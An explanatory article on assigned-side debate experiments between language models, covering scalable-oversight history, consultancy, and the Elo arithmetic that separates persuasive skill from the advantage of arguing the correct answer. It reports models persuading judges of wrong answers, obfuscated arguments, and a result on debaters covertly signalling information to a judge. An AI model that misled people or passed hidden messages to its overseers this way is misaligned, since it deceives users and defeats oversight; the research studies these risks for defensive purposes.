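# Assigned-side debates between language models: separating persuasive skill from the advantage of being right

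## What assigned-side debate is and why both sides are argued

Assigned-side debate is an experimental method for studying how well language models persuade. An experimenter takes a question with a known answer and tells one model to argue for the correct answer and another to argue for a wrong one. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads both cases and chooses an answer. The experimenter then has the models swap answers and debate again. AI safety researchers developed the method because they expect people to have to check the work of systems that know more than they do, and they wanted to find out whether a debate between two such systems would reveal the truth. The experiments also help show how much of a model's persuasive success comes from skill at arguing and how much comes from having the right answer.

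### Influence and correctness

Language models often work in groups, reading one another's answers and revising their own. If one model keeps changing the others' answers, it may argue well, or it may just be right more often, in which case the others do well to follow it. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with independent errors, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. They disagree on 42% of the questions, and the stronger model is right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A listener who only checks facts will therefore usually side with the stronger model, and a count of changed answers will make that model look very persuasive however well it argues.

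Ordinary influence scores have this problem. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and then showed each model the label and explanation of a peer that had disagreed with it. They repeated each step ten times and measured how much the probability of the peer's label rose. They define a model's persuasiveness as the average shift it produces in the models that read its label and explanation, whether or not the label was correct. The shifts were large, above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 in most cases. Ignoring correctness is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a mixed group of models will behave, but the resulting score doesn't show why a listener moved.

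Counting correct answers doesn't settle it either. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* that a model that adopts a peer's correct answer and a model that merely defers to a confident peer can end up with the same mark. They let three copies of a model read one another's answers over several rounds, and compared the results with a control in which the copies reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Reading each other's answers made the group slightly more accurate than a simple majority vote over the first answers. But it also spread some mistakes, raising the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over the control.

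To solve this, the experimenter assigns the answers and has every debater defend the correct one exactly as often as a wrong one. No model can then win more debates merely by picking the right answer.

### How a debate runs

The best-known experiments draw their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice comprehension questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters; the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes the arguments that human writers produced for each answer. Both quote the same passage, in which the ship's machine pleads with a passenger to avoid injury because its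 masters would be displeased. The case for the correct answer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The case for the wrong answer is that masters who insist on undamaged captives sound very much like bounty hunters. That argument is plausible enough that a judge who hasn't read the story might well accept it.

Between language models, a match in the version of Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, goes like this:

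1. The experimenter picks a question and two candidate answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.
2. Each debater receives the story, the rules of the game and its assigned answer. The two sets of instructions are otherwise nearly identical.
3. In each of three rounds both debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each, having read everything from the earlier rounds. They defend their own answer and attack the other. They may quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text.
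4. The judge, who has no access to the story, reads the whole transcript and picks an answer. The debater who was defending that answer wins.

In an interactive variant the judge may also comment or put questions to the debaters after each round.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a looser format with human debaters. The judge starts by stating a probability for each answer, updates it after every round, and decides when to stop. The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3, so overstating confidence is a bad strategy. Each debater's score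 is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so a losing debater still gains by moving the judge from 10% to 30%.

### How a consultancy runs

To find out whether having an opponent matters, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single persuader (the consultant) argues for one of the two answers while the judge asks questions. The judge sees both answers and knows that the consultant may be defending the wrong one. Michael and colleagues chose the consultant's answer at random, with even odds, and doubled the length limits so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant on each answer. A judge who always believes the consultant will score 50%. To do better, the judge has to recognize when the consultant is wrong without an opponent's help.

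Consultancy represents a pessimistic view of how companies train language models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, training rewards plausibility. A consultant assigned to defend a false answer half the time is a worst case of this problem, and perhaps too pessimistic. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that the even odds probably make consultancy a weak baseline for debate to beat.

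### Why experimenters assign the sides and then swap them

If two capable models could choose which answer to defend, they would often choose the same one, and the judge would have nothing to decide. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that in every match one debater argued for the correct answer and the other argued against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that began this line of research, gives a reason for assigning sides to human players. Both might simply prefer to be honest, so it helps to assign the sides at random and force one of them to lie. A similar reason applies to commercial language models, since their makers train them to be honest.

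Even when sides are assigned, a debater may win a single match because its answer was easier to defend. Khan and colleagues therefore ran each pairing twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the two win rates. Since both debaters argue the same answers over the two matches, any remaining lead is due to the debater rather than the answer. Researchers often convert this lead into an Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the correct answers are marked, researchers can also use the same matches to measure how much better each debater does on the right side than on the wrong one.

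A side swap requires the debaters to write new arguments, while changing the order in which the judge sees the two debaters leaves their arguments the same. Language models acting as judges tend to favour an answer for its position on the page, so Khan and colleagues showed each transcript to the model judges in both orders to cancel that out.

Human debating contests also assign sides, and Irving and colleagues contrast them with their own proposal, in which the players choose. Courtrooms are a closer parallel in some ways. Trial lawyers argue for whichever party they represent, and Michael and colleagues cite an old complaint that outcomes depend on how skilful the advocates are. A court can't do much about that, but an experimenter can put the same model on both sides, or swap the sides and measure the difference in skill. However, the results describe models arguing for assigned sides,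 and a debater that picks its own answer may behave differently.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI agents. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," because a liar has to defend a whole story while an honest opponent needs to refute only one part of it. If that premise holds, agents trained against copies of themselves should learn that honesty wins, and a judge much weaker than either agent could rely on the result.

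Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look better again. The judge only needs to know enough to settle this last point, not everything about Alaska and Bali.

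The 2018 paper describes the premise as an empirical matter. Assigning sides makes it testable, because the premise predicts that debaters will do better when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one. The paper includes a small test of this kind, using handwritten digits instead of language. Two game-playing programs could see an image of a digit, but the judge, a simple image classifier, could not. One program had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. After a debate over six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to announce its false digit in advance, and on 74.4% without that rule. Neither program could fake a pixel, whereas debaters using words can make false claims.

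Even if the premise holds, it ensures only that the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a debater can win with acceptable arguments while choosing and framing them to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter.

### Tests with human debaters

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so people took their place. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on tricky physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever,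 motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The debater on the wrong side dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from weak spots.

The team responded with stricter rules, including a form of cross-examination, but then ran into a harder problem, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A debater builds a long case with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest opponent knows that the case is wrong but can't say where. This directly challenges the 2018 premise, because the lie is easy to tell and hard to refute.

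Two studies led from New York University then tested short written debates on QuALITY questions. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for assigned answers, about half of them wrong, with a bonus whenever a judge picked their side. Judges had 90 seconds with the passage, and did best when they saw the writers' chosen quotations without the arguments. The follow-up added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges more time, but still found no gain. Under the milder of two penalties for wrong answers, judges were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference too small to be reliable. Writers earned a larger bonus for winning with a wrong answer, because Parrish and colleagues assumed that attacking a correct answer is harder.

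Michael and colleagues got the first clearly positive result, in 2023. Their debaters included a dozen members of the university's debate team, and their judges could question the debaters but never saw the passage. Judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. The researchers suspect they succeeded where the earlier studies had not because the debates were longer, the judges could ask questions and the passage was hidden, though they did not test these factors separately. They also collected the debates and the consultancies over different months with a changing group of participants, so the ten-point difference should be interpreted with some caution.

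The same study also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as debater and as consultant. Debate showed no advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. This was because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could tell they were wrong. When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time if the consultant was human and 87% if it was GPT-4. When GPT-4 defended the correct answer, they were right only 74% of the time. The overall 80% hides this difference, which is a good reason to always report the two sides separately.

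### Model debaters and the knowledge gap

Models took over as debaters during 2023 and 2024. Early attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models lost track of the argument and did not engage with their opponents. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a simplified format in which one model writes a single opening statement for each answer without seeing the opposing statement. Before going further, the project had to check that the model would make a reasonable case for a wrong answer rather than refuse or write nonsense. Khan and colleagues then ran full three-round debates with human and model judges, and Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the design to nine sets of questions.

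Nearly all of this work depends on the debaters knowing more than the judge. Debate is meant for systems more capable than their judges, but such systems were scarce, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Hiding the story from the judge is an easy way to do that. It also keeps the judge from having much of an opinion beforehand. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's prior lay between 45% and 55%. The debaters then revealed, on average, 3.5% of the story. Verified quotations matter a great deal here, and they probably favour the correct side, since a story tends to contain more real evidence for what happens in it than for what doesn't.

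Hiding a text from the judge is only one way to make the debaters know more. Irving, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A debater can quote a missing page of a story to the judge, but a judge who can't follow a proof needs a different kind of help. Kenton and colleagues included questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. On those questions, reading a debate gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

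## Splitting win rates into debater skill and truth advantage

After a side swap, the experimenter knows how often the first debater in each pair beat the second when arguing for the correct answer, and how often it won when arguing for the wrong one. Simple arithmetic on these two win rates gives separate estimates of debater skill and truth advantage. The worked examples use made-up win rates for three imaginary debaters, A, B and C.

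### From win rates to Elo points

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time when A argues for the correct answer and 55% of the time when A argues for the wrong one. B then wins 45% of the time with the correct answer and 20% with the wrong one. A's two rates average 67.5%, which is above 50%, so A is more persuasive than B by the rule Khan and colleagues use.

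Percentages are awkward to add and subtract, though. A debater that wins half its debates has room to gain 20 percentage points, but one that already wins 90% doesn't. Statisticians get around this with odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A win rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at a win rate of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Elo points are log-odds in different units:

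Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

Odds of 10 to 1 are therefore worth 400 points, and odds of 1 to 10 are worth −400. A's 80% comes to 241 points and its 55% to 35. A lead of *d* points converts back to a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so researchers pick one debater and set its rating to zero. The size of a point is also a convention. The formula in Kenton and colleagues divides by 500, while the one in Khan and colleagues divides by 400, so odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a 500-point gap on the Kenton scale and a 400-point gap on the Khan scale. A lead of 138 points on the Khan scale would be about 172 on the Kenton scale.

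### The additive model

The simplest model of a debate has two terms. One is the skill gap *S*, which is A's lead over B whatever they are arguing for. The other is the truth advantage *T*, which goes to whichever debater has the correct answer. In Elo points:

- A's log-odds when A is right = *S* + *T*
- A's log-odds when A is wrong = *S* − *T*

*T* has a minus sign when A is wrong because it is then helping B. Adding the two lines gives 2*S*, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2*T*. So the skill gap is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the truth advantage is half their difference. For A and B:

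- *S* = (241 + 35) / 2 = 138 points
- *T* = (241 − 35) / 2 = 103 points

Sports statisticians have long used the same model for home advantage. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the log-odds that the home team wins equal the difference in merit between the teams plus a constant. Having the correct answer is like playing at home, and a side swap is like a return match at the other team's ground. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the constant as a factor that multiplies the home team's odds and is the same for every team. In the example, having the correct answer multiplies a debater's odds of winning by about 1.8.

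The truth advantage, *T*, combines everything that favours the correct side without separating the sources. These may include better evidence, a judge's prior that leans towards the correct answer, and concessions by debaters on the wrong side.

Converting A's average win rate of 67.5% into Elo points gives a lead of 127, not 138. A percentage point corresponds to more Elo points near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so averaging before converting gives a different result from averaging after. The two methods nearly agree here, but the gap between them grows when the truth advantage is large. Suppose the skill gap stays at 138 points and the truth advantage rises to 400. A would then win 96% of debates from the right side and 18% from the wrong side. The average is 57%, which converts to a lead of only 48 points instead of 138. This happens because both debaters' averages are close to 50% when having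 the correct answer decides most debates.

Khan and colleagues calculate their overall ratings from averaged win rates, so those ratings are subject to this compression. The average still correctly describes how often A beats B when each argues both sides equally often, whether or not the additive model is true. But it doesn't fully separate skill from truth advantage.

### Why skill cancels in self-play

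In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model, so the skill gap is zero. The copy with the correct answer then wins with log-odds of *T*, and the judge is right whenever that copy wins:

judge accuracy in self-play = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*T*/400))

With a truth advantage of 103 points, accuracy is about 64%. Butler and Whelan derive the same expression for the imaginary case of a team playing itself, and note that it measures home advantage.

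Khan and colleagues define a debater's judge accuracy as how often the judge picks the correct answer when the debater argues against itself, so in the additive model it depends only on the truth advantage. Two strong debaters will produce the same accuracy as two weak ones if being right adds the same number of points for both pairs. If more skilled debaters lead judges to the correct answer more often, their truth advantage must be larger. Khan and colleagues found that the truth advantage grew with skill in their 2024 tournament.

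Skill doesn't cancel as completely in other set-ups. Over the two matches between A and B, the judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time when A argues for it and 45% of the time when B does. The average is 62.5%, slightly below the 64% for self-play, and a wider skill gap would lower it further.

In consultancy, there is no opponent whose skill can offset the consultant's. Suppose being right still adds 103 points, and the consultant's persuasive skill adds 400. The judge will believe the consultant 95% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, so accuracy averaged over the two sides is about 55%. Accuracy gets closer to 50% as the consultant's skill increases, even though the advantage of being right stays the same.

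### Is the wrong-side win rate a pure measure of persuasion?

A simpler method is to ignore the right-side results and rank debaters by their wrong-side win rates. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that any debate won with the wrong answer must be due to persuasive skill, because the debater gets no help from the truth.

But when a debater argues the wrong side, the truth helps the opponent. In the additive model, the wrong-side log-odds are *S* − *T*, so the truth advantage affects them as much as it affects the right-side log-odds. This can change a ranking. For example, a third debater, C, beats B 95% of the time from the right side but only 25% of the time from the wrong side.

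| | A against B | C against B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-side win rate | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong-side win rate | 55% | 25% |
| Average win rate | 67.5% | 60% |
| Lead calculated from the average | 127 points | 70 points |
| Skill gap *S* | 138 points | 160 points |
| Truth advantage *T* | 103 points | 351 points |

A has a higher win rate than C, both from the wrong side and on average, but C has the higher skill estimate. C loses most of its wrong-side debates because being right is a much larger advantage in its matches.

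Wrong-side win rates rank debaters by skill only if the debaters face the same opponents on the same questions with the same judge, and the truth advantage is equal for all of them. Researchers can meet the first three conditions through careful design, and breaking any of them can badly distort the ranking.

A debater's win rate depends on its opponent. A wins 55% of its wrong-side debates against B, but would win only 36% against a copy of itself. In self-play, every debater's wrong-side win rate equals 100% minus the judge's accuracy, so it can't be used to rank debaters by skill.

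The choice of judge affects the measured skill gap between debaters. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same transcripts of debates between a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and a much stronger version of its GPT-4-Turbo. Averaged over both sides, the weaker debater won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 25% when Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was, and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The stronger debater's lead was 262 Elo points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 144 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

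Questions differ in how much they favour the truth. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, account for this in one of their rating systems by giving each question its own difficulty rating. They treat the two debaters as a team that tries to get the judge to the correct answer. The judge's chance of being right depends on the team's rating minus the question's difficulty.

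Without such ratings, pooling easy and hard questions distorts the estimates even when every debater answers the same list. Suppose A is 138 points more skilled than B on every question, while the truth advantage is zero on half of the questions and 400 points on the other half. A's pooled win rate would be about 82% when arguing the correct side and 43% when arguing the incorrect side. The formulas would then give a skill gap of about 111 points instead of 138, and a truth advantage of about 156 instead of the true average of 200.

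Equal truth advantage is the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on the debaters and the experimenter can't arrange it. The evidence is against assuming it. In the 2024 tournament, the truth advantage grew with skill. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for language models. Kenton and colleagues found that all their debaters did better with the correct answer, but saw no clear trend with skill.

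The wrong-side win rate is still worth reporting because it measures how often a model wins with a false answer, whatever the mixture of skill and truth advantage. This matters to anyone worried about a model misleading people. By this measure, A is clearly more dangerous than C.

### Separate ratings for the right and wrong sides

The example has now outgrown the simplest model. If the truth were worth the same to everyone, matches against B would give the same value of *T* for A and for C, but they give 103 and 351. The usual solution is to give every debater two ratings, a right-side rating *R* and a wrong-side rating *W*. In any debate, the right-side rating of one debater meets the wrong-side rating of the other:

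- A's log-odds when A is right = *R*(A) − *W*(B)
- A's log-odds when A is wrong = *W*(A) − *R*(B)

Khan and colleagues use this form, as do Kenton and colleagues, who treat their five debaters as ten players. Butler and Whelan explain that the sports version treats each team as two, one at home and one away. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, apply the idea to opinions rather than right and wrong answers, calculating separate ratings for models arguing in line with their earlier opinion and against it.

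A debater's skill is now the average of its two ratings, and its truth advantage is *R* − *W*. Half the sum of the two log-odds still gives the skill gap between A and B, but half the difference now gives the average of their truth advantages. The 103 points in the example are therefore an average, so A's truth advantage is 206 if B's is zero, and 103 if B's is also 103.

### Why two debaters are not enough

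Ordinary matches between A and B can't determine how they share those points, however many are played. If a set of four ratings fits the results, adding 50 points to both A's right-side rating and B's wrong-side rating leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, because these two ratings are only compared with each other. But the change raises A's truth advantage by 50 points and lowers B's by 50.

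The two win rates from the side swap can't determine all four ratings, because setting one rating to zero still leaves three unknowns. For models of this family, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the general condition: once one rating or the average is fixed, the comparisons determine the rest if they link all the players into a single network. Here the players are the right-side and wrong-side versions of each debater. The side swap compares A's right-side version with B's wrong-side version, and A's wrong-side version with B's right-side version, but no comparison links the two pairs.

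Self-play adds the missing link, because it matches A's right-side version against A's wrong-side version. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in 70% of debates between two copies of A. That is worth 147 points, which must be A's own truth advantage. Since A's and B's advantages average 103, B's must be about 59. With B's wrong-side rating set to zero, all four ratings are now known:

| | Right-side rating | Wrong-side rating | Truth advantage |
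|---|---|---|---|
| A | 241 | 94 | 147 |
| B | 59 | 0 | 59 |

The differences between the ratings reproduce the original win rates. A's right-side rating is 241 points above B's wrong-side rating, so A wins 80% of the debates in which it argues the right side. A's wrong-side rating is 35 points above B's right-side rating, so A wins 55% when it argues the wrong side.

Three debaters can do without self-play if each of them meets both of the others. Each pair then gives the average of two truth advantages, and three such averages are enough to work out all three values. For A, the formula is:

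A's truth advantage = *T*(A and B) + *T*(A and C) − *T*(B and C)

Suppose A beats C 89.5% of the time from the right side and 8.3% from the wrong side. The average truth advantage for A and C is then about 395 points. A's own advantage is 103 + 395 − 351 = 147, the same as the self-play result. C's is about 644 points, so C gains far more than A or B from arguing for the correct answer.

With three debaters there are five unknown ratings and six win rates, so one win rate is left over to test the rating model. A's lead over B in skill should equal A's lead over C plus C's lead over B. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, a single number can't describe each debater's skill. For example, one debater may be especially good against a particular opponent.

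Four debaters who meet only their neighbours in a ring are no better off than two, because each match links one debater's right-side version to another's wrong-side version. The side changes at every step around the ring, so after four steps the chain is back at the version it started from. In a ring with an odd number of debaters, the chain reaches the starting debater's other version, which joins the network together. Without self-play, all the ratings can be estimated if a chain of matches connects every debater to every other and at least one ring has an odd number of debaters.

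The 2024 tournament met this condition even though no debater played against itself. Three of the debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 8, 16 or 32 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one, and all three played one another. Their averaged win rates in those matches were between 49% and 51%, so the results don't show which was the most persuasive, but the matches still form the odd ring needed for the right-side and wrong-side ratings.

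### Sampling error

All these estimates are only as reliable as the win rates they are calculated from. The standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* independent debates is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Khan and colleagues used 291 questions for each match in their tournament, so the standard error is about 3 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. A debater that wins 53% of its debates from one side could therefore easily be no better than its opponent.

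Converting to Elo points magnifies the uncertainty of extreme win rates. On 291 questions, the standard error is about 20 points for a win rate near 50% but about 47 points for a win rate of 95%. If all the debates are independent, the skill estimates in the example are 138 ± 16 for A and 160 ± 26 for C (± one standard error). The difference is smaller than its standard error, so a real experiment with these results would not show that C was more skilled than A. If C had won about six fewer debates from the right side, for a win rate of 93% instead of 95%, its skill estimate would have dropped to 129, below A's. By contrast, A's lead in wrong-side win rate is 30 percentage points, nearly eight standard errors.

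Real debates aren't fully independent. Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions about the same story, so a debater that misreads a story may lose several debates. Results are also linked when both sides of a swap use the same questions. If the correct answer to a question is unusually easy to defend, A is likely to win from the right side and lose from the wrong side. These chance effects partly cancel in the skill gap, which makes it more precise, but they add up in the truth advantage, which will be less certain than the simple formula suggests.

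A win rate of 0% or 100% causes a separate problem because its log-odds are infinite. Butler and Whelan show that ratings also have no finite best values when every debater in one part of a larger group has won all its matches against the rest. Researchers usually fit all the ratings at once to match the observed win rates as closely as possible. Khan and colleagues minimized the squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Kenton and colleagues switched to maximum likelihood, which picks the ratings that make the observed results most probable, because they found it worked better with small numbers of games. Both teams estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, recalculating the ratings many times on random resamples of the results.

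Estimating a separate truth advantage for each debater takes more data than estimating skill gaps. In the three-debater example, A's truth advantage depends on six win rates, and its standard error is about 40 points. A single self-play match on 291 questions would measure it with a standard error of about 22 points. To learn how much the truth helps a particular debater, it is therefore better to run self-play as well as a tournament, preferably on the same questions. With too little data, a single truth advantage for all debaters may appear to fit well. Butler and Whelan make this point about home advantage, where one value for all teams often fits the results, perhaps only because there are too few games to show that the teams differ.

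## The tournament in which twenty debaters argued both answers

In December 2023, Khan and colleagues entered 20 language-model debaters in a tournament where each argued for both the correct and the incorrect answers to the same 291 questions. They wanted to know whether more persuasive debaters make it easier or harder for a judge to find the truth. More persuasive debaters made it easier, but more persuasive consultants, who argued without an opponent, made it harder.

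Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and several smaller groups, published the results in 2024. Their paper won a best-paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and researchers still compare new results with theirs. But all the models in the tournament date from 2023 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact win rates don't show how well current models argue.

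### Hard questions with a tempting wrong answer

The questions came from the science-fiction part of QuALITY, where a typical story is about 7,000 tokens long (roughly 5,000 words). QuALITY's creators had tested every question on two groups of people, one with unlimited time and one with 45 seconds to look at the story. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time answered it correctly and called it clear, and fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right. The questions they kept have definite answers that take careful reading to find.

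Each question has four possible answers. The debates used the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. One question is about a girl called Teena who goes hiking with her friend Eddie. The correct answer is that they look for uranium and have lunch. The distractor is that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the hike. Eddie does explain isotopes in the story, and the debater defending the distractor quoted his explanation word for word. The opponent replied that this conversation happens later, at dinner. A human judge who had not read the story gave the correct answer an 85% probability.

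### Twenty debaters from four models

The debaters were told to persuade the judge and warned that verified quotations would be crucial, but they weren't told which answer was correct. Before each argument, the debater wrote private notes, with advice that changed each round: first to give the judge some background, then to attack the opponent's case, then to answer the opponent's criticisms. A program rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

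Khan and colleagues built the debaters from four models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They varied how much work went into each argument to get 20 different levels of skill.

The debaters' main technique was best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* drafts and a second model, here GPT-4-Turbo, picks the most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't see the story. It read each draft followed by a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right, then chose the better answer. The draft's score was the probability that GPT-4-Turbo gave to the debater's answer. In one published example, two drafts scored 99.98% and about 95%, so the debater used the first. The scoring ignores whether an answer is correct, so a debater assigned the wrong answer uses its most convincing argument for it.

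In the other technique, critique and refinement, a model that had read the story wrote several criticisms of a draft. GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the debater rewrote its argument. This worked less well than best-of-*N* for the same number of model calls, perhaps because writing a useful criticism is harder than recognizing a good argument.

The final field had seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The simplest versions used their first draft, and the most elaborate chose from 32 drafts.

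### Forty matches

Testing all 190 possible pairs of the twenty debaters would have been expensive, so Khan and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament, in which debaters face opponents ranked close to them. They stopped after four rounds of ten matches. In each match, the two debaters argued every question twice, switching sides the second time. This produced about 23,000 debates, all judged by GPT-4-Turbo.

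The choice of model mattered most. A version of Claude 2.1 that used critique and refinement beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of debates, averaged over both sides. Extra drafts helped weak debaters a great deal and strong ones only slightly. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its single-draft version 77% of the time, a lead of 214 Elo points. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts beat its four-draft version only 53% of the time, a lead of 24 points.

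### The truth advantage grew with skill

Khan and colleagues then calculated two ratings for every debater, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the wrong answer. The debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer, and the gap between the two ratings was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

As a check, each debater also argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher tournament ratings, and the correlation was strong. Accuracy in self-play is another measure of the truth advantage, so this is the same result again, but it's reassuring that it held on different questions.

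If persuasive skill and the advantage of being right simply added together, a more skilled debater would gain equally whether it argued the right or the wrong answer, and accuracy in self-play would stay the same. The table shows this for an imaginary debater whose overall rating rises by 100 points, and compares it with a case in which the advantage of being right also grows.

| | Right-side rating | Wrong-side rating | Truth advantage | Accuracy in self-play |
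|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improving | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| After, if skill and truth add | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
| After, if the truth advantage grows | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |

In the last row, the debater gains 150 points on the right side and only 50 on the wrong side. Its persuasive skill helps more when it argues for the correct answer, so no single number for skill can describe the improvement. For the same reason, researchers can't measure the truth advantage on weak debaters and assume it will be the same for stronger ones.

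A debater that becomes more persuasive also gets better at defending wrong answers. Judge accuracy still rises in self-play, but only because the opponent becomes equally persuasive. The result can be very different when one debater is stronger. Claude 2.1 beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of debates. Even if it won every debate in which it had the correct answer, it must have won at least 73% of the debates in which it had the wrong one, so the judge was wrong in most of those.

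Skill helped the correct side more, most likely because much of the skill in these debates lies in finding good quotations. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent them. A careful search of the story should turn up more evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the mistakes their human judges made. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence badly.

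The pattern may not hold for debaters that are much better at deception. After an experiment with human debaters, Michael and colleagues warned that judges may have done well partly because the debaters on the wrong side missed their best strategies. Choosing from 32 drafts isn't a very thorough search for such strategies either.

Other experiments give the growing gap moderate support. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which used a trained debater, had found no strong link between a debater's rating and the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues later found that the truth advantage grew slightly with skill when the judge couldn't see the text, but they found no clear trend on other kinds of question. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), models with greater general ability did better on the honest side of a debate but about the same on the deceptive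 side. The pattern was similar on QuALITY, but neither side improved much on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

### How often the judges were right

For their main test of accuracy, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts as both debater and consultant. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and 21 people hired through an annotation company.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
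|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | about 89% or higher |

The figure for people who could read the whole story comes from QuALITY's creators. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum, because they kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly.

Debaters arguing for the correct answer had an advantage of about 200 Elo points with the model judge and about 350 with human judges. The debaters were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the judges.

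The model's figures come from the 47 questions in the human test, so their standard error is about 6 percentage points. The difference between 48% and 54% could easily be chance, but the difference between 54% and 76% is too large to be. Debate also beat consultancy when Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 questions.

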